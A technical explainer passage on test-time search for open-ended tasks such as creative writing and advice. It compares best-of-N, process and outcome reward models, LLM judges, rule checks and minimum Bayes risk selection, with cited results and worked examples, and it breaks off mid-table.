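# Test-time search for tasks without verifiable rewards: creative writing and open-ended question answering

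## What test-time search does and what it needs from a score

Test-time search is a way to get a better answer from a language model by using more computation when it answers. A program has the model write several answers, or explore several unfinished ones, and picks one by some score. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The method developed in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell a right answer from a wrong one. No such check exists for a short story, a piece of advice or a long explanation, and this causes most of the difficulty in searching over such texts.

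### Sampling and ways to search

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a raw number to every token in its vocabulary. To turn these numbers into probabilities, the program divides each one by a setting called the temperature, T, then takes exponentials and scales the results to sum to 1. It draws the next token at random from these probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different texts. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the texts vary more. If two tokens have raw numbers 2 and 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. Each complete answer drawn for the same prompt is called a *candidate*.

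Best-of-N, the simplest search, samples N candidates, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. Generating ten candidates takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, and scoring them takes more.

Beam search over steps scores drafts before they are complete. For example, a program might keep four partial answers at a time. The model proposes several next steps for each, a scorer rates every extended draft, and the program keeps the best four, repeating until the drafts are complete. Best-of-N is the special case with a single step, as *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) notes. Pruning early saves computation on bad openings, but once the program has dropped every draft that could have led to the right answer, no later computation can recover it, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains. Dropping a draft is safe only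 if failing the scorer's check guarantees that every continuation would fail too, and learned scorers generally give no such guarantee.

Self-consistency doesn't need a scorer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models with worked examples so that each response reasoned step by step and ended with "The answer is" and a value. They sampled 40 responses per question, used a parser to extract the value from each, and returned the most common value. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 74.4% correct with this method, compared with 56.5% for a single response built from the most probable token at every position. People call the procedure majority voting, although the most common answer often has less than half the votes.

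The vote is based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. It works only if a program can count matching answers. Forty short stories would all be different texts, so each would get one vote. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, though they thought it might extend to free text given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

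### Where scores come from

A *rule verifier* is a program that scores an answer by a fixed rule. It may compare a number with the known answer, run a set of tests, or check a formal proof line by line. Its score is a *verifiable reward*. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes this reward from the scores described below on the grounds that a rule's result is checked rather than predicted.

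A *reward model* is a model trained to score answers, usually using human preferences between pairs of answers. Its score is a prediction of how those people would judge an answer they haven't seen.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores only the finished answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final number matched the answer key, and trained a model to predict the label. The trained ORM can score new solutions without an answer key, but labelling its training data required one, which is a problem for tasks that have none.

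A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of an unfinished answer, usually after training on step-by-step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60. PRMs can be biased and badly calibrated, like any learned scorer, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns against treating them as ground truth.

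An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers. It accepts any text and needs no answer key, so it is the obvious tool for essays and stories. But on reasoning benchmarks, an off-the-shelf model with a judging prompt often does worse than a verifier trained for the job, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025).

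### Coverage and selection

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) split the success of repeated sampling into two parts. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is right. *Selection*, which they call precision, is finding that candidate.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20% of its samples. Ten independent samples all fail with probability 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, so there is an 89% chance that at least one is correct. Picking one of the ten at random still gives a correct answer only 20% of the time, so any improvement, up to 89%, must come from the score used to choose among them.

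With an imperfect checker, how often search returns a correct answer depends on how rare correct candidates are. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the answers that pass. On the question above, the system is right about 78% of the time. On a harder question, where only 1% of samples are correct, drawing a hundred samples gives 63% coverage, but about five wrong answers pass for every correct one, and the system is right 17% of the time. Accuracy falls because a larger share of the samples are wrong, even though the checker's error rate is the same.

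Voting fails differently, because more samples make the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. If 20% of samples are correct, more samples favor the correct answer when the other 80% scatter over dozens of values, but they favor a mistake when 30% of samples share it.

Stories can't be counted as correct or incorrect, but the same split applies. If the quality of a model's candidates follows a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred lies 2.51 above. This gain is the graded version of coverage. A scorer whose ratings correlate with quality at 0.3 recovers about three tenths of it, so choosing from ten candidates improves quality by less than half a standard deviation on average. This estimate optimistically assumes that the ratings are as reliable for the highest-rated candidates as for ordinary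 ones. If the candidates all say nearly the same thing, the standard deviation is small and even a perfect scorer can improve quality only slightly.

### Early results, 2021 to 2024

The first large gains came from code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 hand-written programming problems. The best version solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. Choosing from 100 samples the one with the highest mean log-probability, roughly the model's average confidence in its own tokens, raised this to 44.5%. Choosing a sample that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%, but the same tests also graded the programs. The 77.5% is therefore coverage, the ceiling for a perfect selector, and a user without tests would have been nearer 44.5%. The best temperature also depended on the number of samples. For one mid-sized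 model it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred, because variety helps only when there are several samples to choose from.

DeepMind's AlphaCode kept selection separate from grading. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) sampled many programs for each contest problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, clustered the rest, and submitted at most ten for grading on hidden tests. AlphaCode solved 34.2% of held-out problems. Earlier systems had solved around 1 to 5% of problems in existing datasets.

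In mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues ranked 100 solutions per problem with their ORM and gained about as much as they would have from a model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then fell. They suspected that a bigger pool eventually contains wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Lightman and colleagues later used best-of-N with a PRM to reach 78.2% on a subset of MATH, a harder competition-style benchmark. The PRM beat both their ORM and a majority vote, by a margin that grew with N. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) matched the search strategy to the difficulty of each question and equalled best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation, though the hardest questions barely benefited.

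Brown and colleagues found that drawing more samples improved coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, much more than it improved the accuracy of the selected answers. When they increased the number of Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of answers selected by voting or a reward model rose, at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

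### The picture in 2026

Selectors have improved a great deal since then, at least in mathematics. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 responses to each of 186 contest problems from 2025 and 2026. At least one of Qwen3.6's responses was correct on 94.6% of problems, and an LLM judge without access to the answer key picked a correct one on 86.6%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the gap was about 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on how long the model reasoned.

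A poorly chosen score can still make search less accurate than taking a single response. On a separate set of 120 contest problems, a single response from another Qwen model was right 75.6% of the time. Choosing among 80 responses by mean log-probability, the rule that had helped Codex in 2021, lowered accuracy to 65.8%. A plain vote reached 78.3%, while coverage was 91.7%. The tasks and models differ too much from those in the Codex tests to say why the rule helped there and hurt here, but it is a poor candidate for a universal score.

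Hariri and colleagues also measured how much an answer key helps a scorer. Across 104,160 responses, a small verifier given the key ranked a random correct response above a random wrong one about 98% of the time. The much larger Qwen3.6, judging without the key, did so 87% of the time. Scorers for open-ended tasks must also judge without a key, and usually no key exists.

Surveying the field, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, treat generating candidates and recognising the best one as distinct problems, and list what each kind of search requires:

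| Method | What it requires | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | A reliable selector | The selector is biased, or the candidates are too alike |
| Self-consistency | A rule for when two answers are the same | Samples share an error and outvote the truth |
| Search over partial answers | A way to evaluate unfinished work | A noisy evaluator prunes the promising branch |

Search helps a great deal on mathematics tasks that meet those requirements. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that beam search with a PRM raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to roughly that of a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. Short-story writing meets none of the requirements without further work.

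### How much a program can check

A task has *no verifiable reward* when nobody can write a fixed rule that separates good answers from bad ones. This is a matter of degree, and few tasks are at either extreme.

Arithmetic answers are among the easiest to score because a program can compare two numbers. The worst errors are usually caused by formatting. V and colleagues give the example of a rule that marks "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

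Tests are a less reliable check on a program than they seem, because they try only some inputs. Li and colleagues found that older programming datasets had false positive rates of 30 to 60%, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes every test. They cut the rate to 4% by adding tests. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues examined 122 contest problems and found 35 whose tests rejected supposedly correct solutions.

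A simple rule can misjudge a factual answer written in prose, even when the facts are settled. If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, a rule that looks for "George Eliot" will reject "Mary Ann Evans", Eliot's real name, and accept "certainly not George Eliot". For medical advice, a program can confirm that a dose falls within a listed range but not that the advice suited the patient, and the outcome that might settle this may come years later or never. For a short story, a program can count the words and look for a required sentence, but a dull story can easily pass both checks.

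The literature does not always separate tasks that have a ground truth from tasks that don't. In a table of search tasks and their rewards, *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) lists a creative-writing exercise in the same row as grade-school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for matching the ground truth, although the writing exercise has no ground truth.

A check can be missing for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes a right answer exists and only the matching fails, as with *Middlemarch*. A language model can then compare meanings instead of strings. For informal mathematics, Brown and colleagues suggest building a converter that rewrites the answer in a form a proof checker accepts.

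In other cases, no reference answer exists. An output can still be scored if a rule can test the property that matters. A proof checker, for example, accepts any valid proof, including one nobody has seen before. But no such rule can test whether an explanation leaves a beginner less confused, so the scorer must judge the text without a reference answer or a rule.

In the remaining case, competent readers disagree. Two good editors may choose different stories from the same ten without either making a mistake. Better matching and a more accurate scorer do not help until somebody decides whose judgement the score should predict. Training a reward model on the pooled preferences of many readers amounts to choosing their average judgement, and the story the model ranks first may not be any reader's favourite.

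## Why step scores and rule checks do not carry over

The mathematics and code results relied heavily on process reward models (PRMs) and rule verifiers. Both can be run on prose, and a PRM will score every line of a short story, but the training labels that make its scores meaningful in mathematics are hard to produce for stories.

### How a process reward model gets its labels

A PRM learns from example solutions with a label on each step. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), which describes a verifier for written proofs, these labels mostly come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

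Lightman and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to MATH problems with each step on its own line. Human annotators then marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Neutral covered steps that were valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Even with human labels, the team used an answer key to help choose which solutions to label. They favoured solutions that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had almost certainly misjudged a step in each. In smaller experiments, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

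In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a model called the completer continues the solution from that step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The *soft* label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and the *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The team sampled eight continuations per step and trained its PRM on hard labels, which fit more easily into standard language-model training.

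The researchers also labeled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched the human labels 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more, because a wrong step gets a good label if even one continuation reaches the right answer. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance of this is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as continuations were added, though PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well. When the PRM chose among 256 candidates from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it got 44.5% of 500 MATH problems right, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a plain vote.

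Lightman's annotators judged whether a step was correct given the steps before it, while Math-Shepherd uses continuations to measure where a step tends to lead. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that this distinction matters for search over unfinished answers, because a typical reward model may overlook what they will lead to. It matters even more for stories, because a faultless first page can still lead to a poor story.

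### What the labels presuppose

Both procedures need an answer that divides into steps. A line of algebra is true or false given the lines before it. A story divides into sentences or scenes, but "the kitchen smelled of paraffin" is neither correct nor incorrect, and whether it belongs in the story may depend on a fire forty paragraphs later. Some parts of advice can be marked true or false. If someone asks how to tell an employer about an illness, an annotator with legal training could mark a sentence about what the employer may legally ask. But if the next sentence recommends waiting until after a performance review, the annotator would have to judge what suits a person they have never met.

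Scoring a step by sampling continuations also requires a final answer that can be checked, and neither the story nor the advice has one. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that step rewards built on hand-written criteria often require objective reference answers, which are hard to obtain for complex tasks. Mathematical proofs pose the same problem because they have no final number to match, and *LeanPRM* lists neither PRM800K nor Math-Shepherd as covering open-ended proofs.

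A PRM can be trained without known answers, though. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model verify each mathematical solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. On a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, a PRM trained on these verdicts scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 66.4 for a PRM whose labels came from a verifier that had seen the correct answer. The paper suggests that knowing the answer biases the verifier toward accepting bad steps in solutions that end correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that end incorrectly. On 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves, the majority verdicts matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for single verifications.

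Voting over a verifier's verdicts helps when each step is either right or wrong, because the verifier's random mistakes tend to cancel. Taking the majority of sixteen verdicts on a story's opening would only give a steadier estimate of one judge's taste, since there is no correct answer to approach.

Stopping at the first mistake makes sense if errors persist, as they usually do in a calculation, but in fiction they often don't. A contradiction on page two may turn out on page ten to be a narrator's lie, and a flat opening may be there to make a later scene more striking. Advice can contain both kinds of error. A wrong dose stays dangerous unless the text later corrects it, while a brusque opening does little lasting harm.

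Finally, anyone who prunes unfinished drafts assumes that a partial answer helps predict the quality of the finished one. The obvious way to test this for a story is to continue its opening several times and evaluate the results, as Math-Shepherd does with partial math solutions.

### A worked example

In an invented maths example, six of eight continuations from a step reach the right answer, so the step's soft label is 0.75. In an invented story example, an opening is continued eight times, and a judge scores the finished stories 6, 7, 7, 5, 8, 6, 7 and 6 out of ten. The mean score is 6.5, with a standard error (the typical random error in that mean) of 0.33.

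The mathematical estimate is noisy too, with a standard error of 0.15, but it rarely needs to be precise. A serious mistake lowers the share of successes towards zero, while a step whose true value is 0.75 would fail all eight times only once in about 65,000 trials. Story openings from the same model may differ much less. If another opening is truly 0.3 points better on average and its scores vary as much, it takes about 76 continuations of each opening for that gap to equal two standard errors. Even then, the measured gap would fall below that threshold about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 150 continuations of each.

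Those continuations are finished stories, so after writing 76 from each opening, the program has 152 complete stories and could return the highest-scored one. If the scores follow a bell curve, that story scores roughly 2.4 points above average, eight times the gap between the openings. Some of that 2.4-point lead is luck in the judge's scoring. But using the 152 stories to choose an opening would be better only if real differences between the stories accounted for less than about an eighth of the variance in scores.

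A label also needs a definition of success. The opening's value is 0.875 if success means a score of at least 6, 0.5 if it means at least 7, and 0.125 if it means at least 8. The hard label is 1 in all three cases.

Scoring openings can still weed out very bad ones, because eight continuations of each are enough to show that one opening is two points worse than another. A PRM trained in advance on thousands of openings would also average out much of the noise in individual labels, but not the judge's bias. If the judge overrates ornate prose, it will score every continuation of an ornate opening too high.

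### Judges in place of step scorers

An LLM judge can rate a partial draft without any step labels. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges work as reward models in search. Its benchmark, JETTS, combines 10 judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with 8 generators of 6.7 to 72 billion, on eight datasets of mathematics, code and instruction following. The judges are open models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026, but the differences between tasks are more likely to hold for newer judges.

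In the reranking task, the judge chooses among ten responses: nine random samples and one *greedy* response, built from the most probable token at every position. The benchmark measures the judge's normalised helpfulness:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here p_judge is the average performance of the responses the judge picks, p_greedy that of the greedy responses, and p_oracle that of the responses a perfect selector picks. If greedy responses are right 60% of the time, a perfect selector 80% and the judge 64%, then h = 0.2. A negative h means the user would have done better on average with the greedy response than with the search.

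| Scorer | Reranking (h) | Beam search (h) | Refinement (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 | – |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
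| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Process reward model (7B) | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |
| Value that means no gain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best judge closed about 18% of the gap between greedy and perfect selection, somewhat more than the best outcome reward model. Comparing responses in pairs usually worked better than rating each from 1 to 5, because judges gave too many responses the top score, but ten responses make 45 pairs to compare. Judges helped most with instruction following, helped somewhat in mathematics, and mostly made results worse in code. On the two mathematics datasets where a program could count votes, no judge reliably beat a majority vote.

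The improvement on instruction following comes from only one of the two datasets. AlpacaEval contains open-ended requests, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, grades the responses. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check. Averaged over the judges, every way of asking for a verdict helped on AlpacaEval, but none helped on IFEval. The datasets differ in other ways, but the AlpacaEval gain may partly reflect that the judges and GPT-4 Turbo favor similar responses, rather than better writing.

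JETTS tests beam search only on mathematics and code, where each line can serve as a step. At every step, the judge ranks ten partial responses, the program keeps the best five, and the generator continues each in two ways. The judge's prompt states that the responses may be unfinished. The best scorer was a process reward model (PRM) with 7 billion parameters, which outperformed judges ten times its size. In mathematics, beam search gave judges little or no improvement over plain reranking, despite many more calls. Researchers later tried judge-guided beam search on medical and science questions (2026).

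Zhou and colleagues also tried completing each partial response before judging it. This helped seven of the ten judges in mathematics and five of ten in code. The same method would let a judge rate a whole story instead of half of one, but the score would depend on a single continuation. In the invented example, such a score has a standard error of nearly a full point.

For refinement, the judge writes a critique, the generator revises its answer up to nine times, and the judge picks one version. The ratio in the table compares the result with the better of the greedy response and ordinary reranking. No judge's ratio exceeded 1, and performance fell most on instruction following, by up to 10%. When the researchers read over a hundred refinements, they found critiques that praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and others that nitpicked the style of correct ones.

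### Step scores outside mathematics

PRMs trained on mathematics can work in closely related subjects. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics, the PRM from Lightman and colleagues picked correct answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their ORM. The benefit is smaller in less related subjects. *VersaPRM* reports that a mathematics PRM beat majority voting by only 1.3% on law questions, while a PRM trained on many subjects beat it by 7.9%.

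That larger gain could come from the step labels or from the wider training data. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of verifier under matched conditions, using training data adapted from VersaPRM. Two types scored the whole response and two scored each step. In each pair, one gave a number directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The main test was MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects.

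Of the two verifiers that gave scores without reasoning first, the step verifier beat the outcome verifier in mathematics, as earlier work had found, but the two were about level across the 14 subjects. Of the two that reasoned first, the outcome verifier was the best of all four and the step verifier was the worst. Most of VersaPRM's gain in law probably came from training on law, since an outcome verifier trained on the same subjects did just as well.

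Lee and colleagues attribute the problem partly to length. A solution's score is the lowest of its step scores, so one wrongly rejected step can give a good answer a low score. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps. A correct ten-step answer then has an 82% chance of having no steps rejected, compared with 36% for a fifty-step answer and 2% for a text with two hundred sentences. Lee and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that a step verifier's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome verifier's stays bounded.

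They also compared each verifier's advantage over a majority vote with the average response length in each of 14 subjects. The correlation was positive for both outcome verifiers, near zero for the direct step verifier, and −0.61 for the step verifier that reasoned first. With so few subjects, only the last correlation is large enough that chance would rarely produce it.

Solutions that recover from a mistake cause another kind of error. In a mathematics benchmark with human step labels, the model made a mistake but still reached the right answer in 15.3% of solutions. Step verifiers did particularly badly on these because, in their training data, everything after a first mistake counts as wrong. Outcome verifiers did better, and they used more than the final answer, because their performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped in intermediate steps from other solutions.

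The labels were also worse outside mathematics, where a language model wrote them because expert annotation in fields like law or medicine is expensive. Artificially flipping labels badly hurt the direct step verifier. The step verifier that reasoned first also lost training data, because its examples had to match the labels at every step. Long responses rarely did, so filtering removed many of the long examples it most needed.

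All of these tests had answer keys. Stories are longer than exam answers, recover from weak passages more often, and would have noisier labels, so every part of the explanation favors scoring finished drafts. But a story scorer has to learn from somebody's preferences, because stories lack the known answers that Lee's outcome verifiers learned from.

### Attempts to score parts of open text

*OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds step scores for general requests without an answer key. The team sampled 64 responses to each prompt and scored them with existing outcome reward models. A program then split the responses into sentences and merged sentences with nearly the same wording to form a tree. A sentence's value is the mean score of all the responses that pass through it. If three responses share an opening sentence and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the sentence gets 0.6. The team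 trained the OpenPRM model to prefer higher-valued passages, and also trained it on comparisons between complete responses.

This is essentially Math-Shepherd's soft label with a reward model's opinion in place of the answer key, and it needs no extra continuations. The team tested the result in best-of-16 and in a beam search that scored each sentence, at roughly equal generation cost:

| Generator and benchmark | One response | Best of 16 | Sentence-level beam search |
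|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 76.5 | 80.7 | 75.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo, AlpacaEval 2 | 45.0 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo, IFEval | 64.2 | 69.5 | 63.4 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates against a reference model. On that benchmark, sentence-level search clearly beat choosing among finished responses, which is the best evidence so far that step scores can help with open text. But a language model grades AlpacaEval 2, and on IFEval, which a program grades, the same search did slightly worse than a single response. One possible reason is that many IFEval instructions concern the whole text, such as its length or last line, so each sentence can look fine while the response as a whole fails to follow them.

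Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models could often pick the better of two responses after seeing only the first part of each. But their test pairs came from RewardBench, which pairs responses from different models. Zhou and colleagues point out that differences in style can then reveal which response is better. Two drafts from the same model have fewer such differences.

The tree also depends on responses that share sentences. Advice from one model often opens in much the same way, so its trees would have useful branches. But if 64 stories begin with 64 different sentences, each opening sentence's value is just the score of its story. AutoCV doesn't need shared sentences. It trains an ORM on finished answers and labels each step by how much it changes the ORM's confidence. For fiction, a scorer trained on finished stories would have to rate fragments.

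*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) evaluates larger pieces of a story. Its reward model receives the plot so far, character profiles and an outline of the next segment, and writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence and originality when it compares continuations. With an outline, a judge can at least check whether the segment does what was planned. That may be as close as fiction comes to a checkable step, though a segment that faithfully follows a dull outline would also pass.

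Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, started instead from a finished text already known to be good, so nobody had to judge an unfinished one. Given a prompt and a well-regarded story, their program searches for a plan that makes the story easier to predict, as measured by *perplexity*, which is low when a language model gives high probability to the words that actually follow. A model drafts a plan and proposes rewrites of one part at a time. The program compares the rewrites with the current version and keeps whichever gives the story the lowest perplexity, so the score never gets worse.

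For the same reason, the method can't guide search on a new request, which has no finished story to predict. The team used it to create 20,000 plans and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, along with reasoning data from other fields. Training on the first-draft plans instead of the refined ones lowered the model's score on literature and arts tasks from 70.6 to 65.7, and on a creative continuation benchmark from 87.5 to 84.5. The search therefore seems to find better plans, at least when language models grade the writing.

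### What rules can still check

Many open-ended requests contain a few requirements that a program can test:

| Requirement | What a program can reject | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A 900-word answer when the limit was 500 | Whether the 500 words are worth reading |
| Format | A bulleted list when the user asked for a letter | Whether the letter would persuade anyone |
| Required content | A story without the sentence the prompt demanded | Whether the sentence belongs where it appears |
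| Citations | A reference that appears in no index | Whether the cited work supports the claim |

Where such a rule exists, the program should run it instead of relying on a judge. The JETTS judges gave no benefit on IFEval, and best-of-16 with OpenPRM raised Llama's score there by about four points. A program that ran the checks on all 16 candidates would succeed whenever at least one candidate passed. The hard part is turning each user's request into a program. V and colleagues note that comprehensive rules take a long time to write, even with a specification language designed for domain experts.

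Filtering leaves fewer candidates to choose from. If a prompt has three independent requirements and a candidate meets each one 80% of the time, about half of the candidates meet all three. A pool of ten shrinks to about five, and the expected advantage of the best candidate over the average falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.16. The rules can't be used to rank the remaining candidates, because they all pass.

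A program can also use some rules to prune unfinished drafts safely. A draft that has passed the word limit or used a forbidden word will break the rule however it continues. But a missing required sentence may still appear later, so the program has to wait until the draft is finished to check for it.

Rules can also adjust a judge's score. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, has a language model grade each story against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, while a program measures repetition, length and blanks. These measurements scale the judge's score and also enter the reward as separate penalties. The same formula could rank candidates at answer time. It works well for penalising repetition, since almost anyone would consider a looping story bad, but less well for rewarding positive features. If a score rewards the number of genuine citations, search will over-optimise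 it by favouring answers padded with genuine but irrelevant ones.

Rules can check a little more when they use tools to verify facts. *OpenReward* (2025) notes that earlier systems verified short claims this way, for example by looking up a date in a calendar, but that it remains unclear how useful such checks are for scoring long answers. A program might confirm every date in an essay on the causes of a war and still be unable to tell whether the essay's argument is better than another's.

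## Selecting the answer the samples agree on

When several candidates pass every rule, a program can choose among them by agreement. Several methods extend self-consistency to text with no final value to count by loosening the test for whether two answers agree. These methods, together called *agreement-based selection*, return the candidate most similar to, or most consistent with, the others.

### Asking the model to find the consensus

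The language model can compare the responses itself. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled eight responses, then used one extra call to put them all in one prompt and ask the same model to pick the most consistent one. They returned its choice unchanged. In one of their examples, each response gave a different list of names, so an ordinary vote would have tied, but the model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the other responses.

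A typical answer should be easier to identify than a good one. In mathematics, where a program could count the votes, the model's pick matched the majority answer more often than the majority answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% when the model picked the answer and 90.4% with an ordinary majority vote.

The method also helped on free text. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, grading models rated 67.7% of PaLM 2-L's selected answers truthful, compared with 62.1% of its greedy ones. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the figure rose from 79.8% to 82.5%. On summaries of government reports, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, rose from 38.8 to 40.2.

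Asking for the most *detailed* summary instead of the most consistent one raised ROUGE-1 further, to 42.4. Longer summaries may score higher because they contain more of the reference's words, but consistency was not the best criterion even on the method's own tests. Shuffling the candidates made little difference. Adding more candidates did not always help, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from eight to sixteen. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model handled the longer prompt less well and counted imperfectly.

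### Choosing by average similarity

*Minimum Bayes risk* selection makes the comparison explicit. It comes from statistics, where it means choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. Given samples y₁ to y_N, the program returns

ŷ = argmax over y of (1/N) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

Here u(y, yⱼ) measures how good y would be if yⱼ were the right answer. Since the right answer is unknown, the method treats each sample in turn as the right answer and selects the candidate with the highest average u.

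Suppose u is 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of samples that match y, and the winner is the most common answer. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) proves this by showing that the expected loss of an answer is 1 minus its share of the samples. If 45% of samples say 12, 30% say 15 and 25% say 9, then returning 12 has the lowest expected loss, 0.55. Majority voting is therefore a special case of minimum Bayes risk. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several other recent methods are special cases too.

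With graded similarity, the calculation works on any text. Take an invented example in which someone asks whether to tell an employer about an illness, and the model writes four answers:

- A: tell your manager now.
- B: tell the personnel department now and ask for adjustments.
- C: tell them now if the illness affects your work, otherwise wait.
- D: wait until after your performance review.

Suppose a similarity measure from 0 to 1 gives these values:

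| | A | B | C | D | Average with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.17 |

C wins because it is the only answer with much in common with D, even though A and B are the two most similar answers. Averaging over the whole pool can favour a compromise in this way.

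Grouping the answers first changes the result. If a program sets D aside as an outlier and averages only among the other three, A scores 0.55, B 0.50 and C 0.45, so A wins. The advice the user gets therefore depends on a technical choice they never see. D loses under both rules, even if waiting is the best advice for this person.

### A judge as the similarity measure

The choice of answer depends on u. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of u in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. They sampled 30 candidates per prompt from each of five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.3. In the main version, the 7-billion-parameter judge model Prometheus-2 receives the prompt, a scoring rubric, one candidate and a second candidate that serves as the reference answer. It rates the first candidate from 1 to 5, and the program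 averages that candidate's ratings over all the references. GPT-4o graded the selected answers on two sets of general requests.

| Rule for choosing among 30 candidates | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points of win rate) | MT-Bench (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, judge | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Highest rating from the same judge without a reference | +1.7 | +0.13 |
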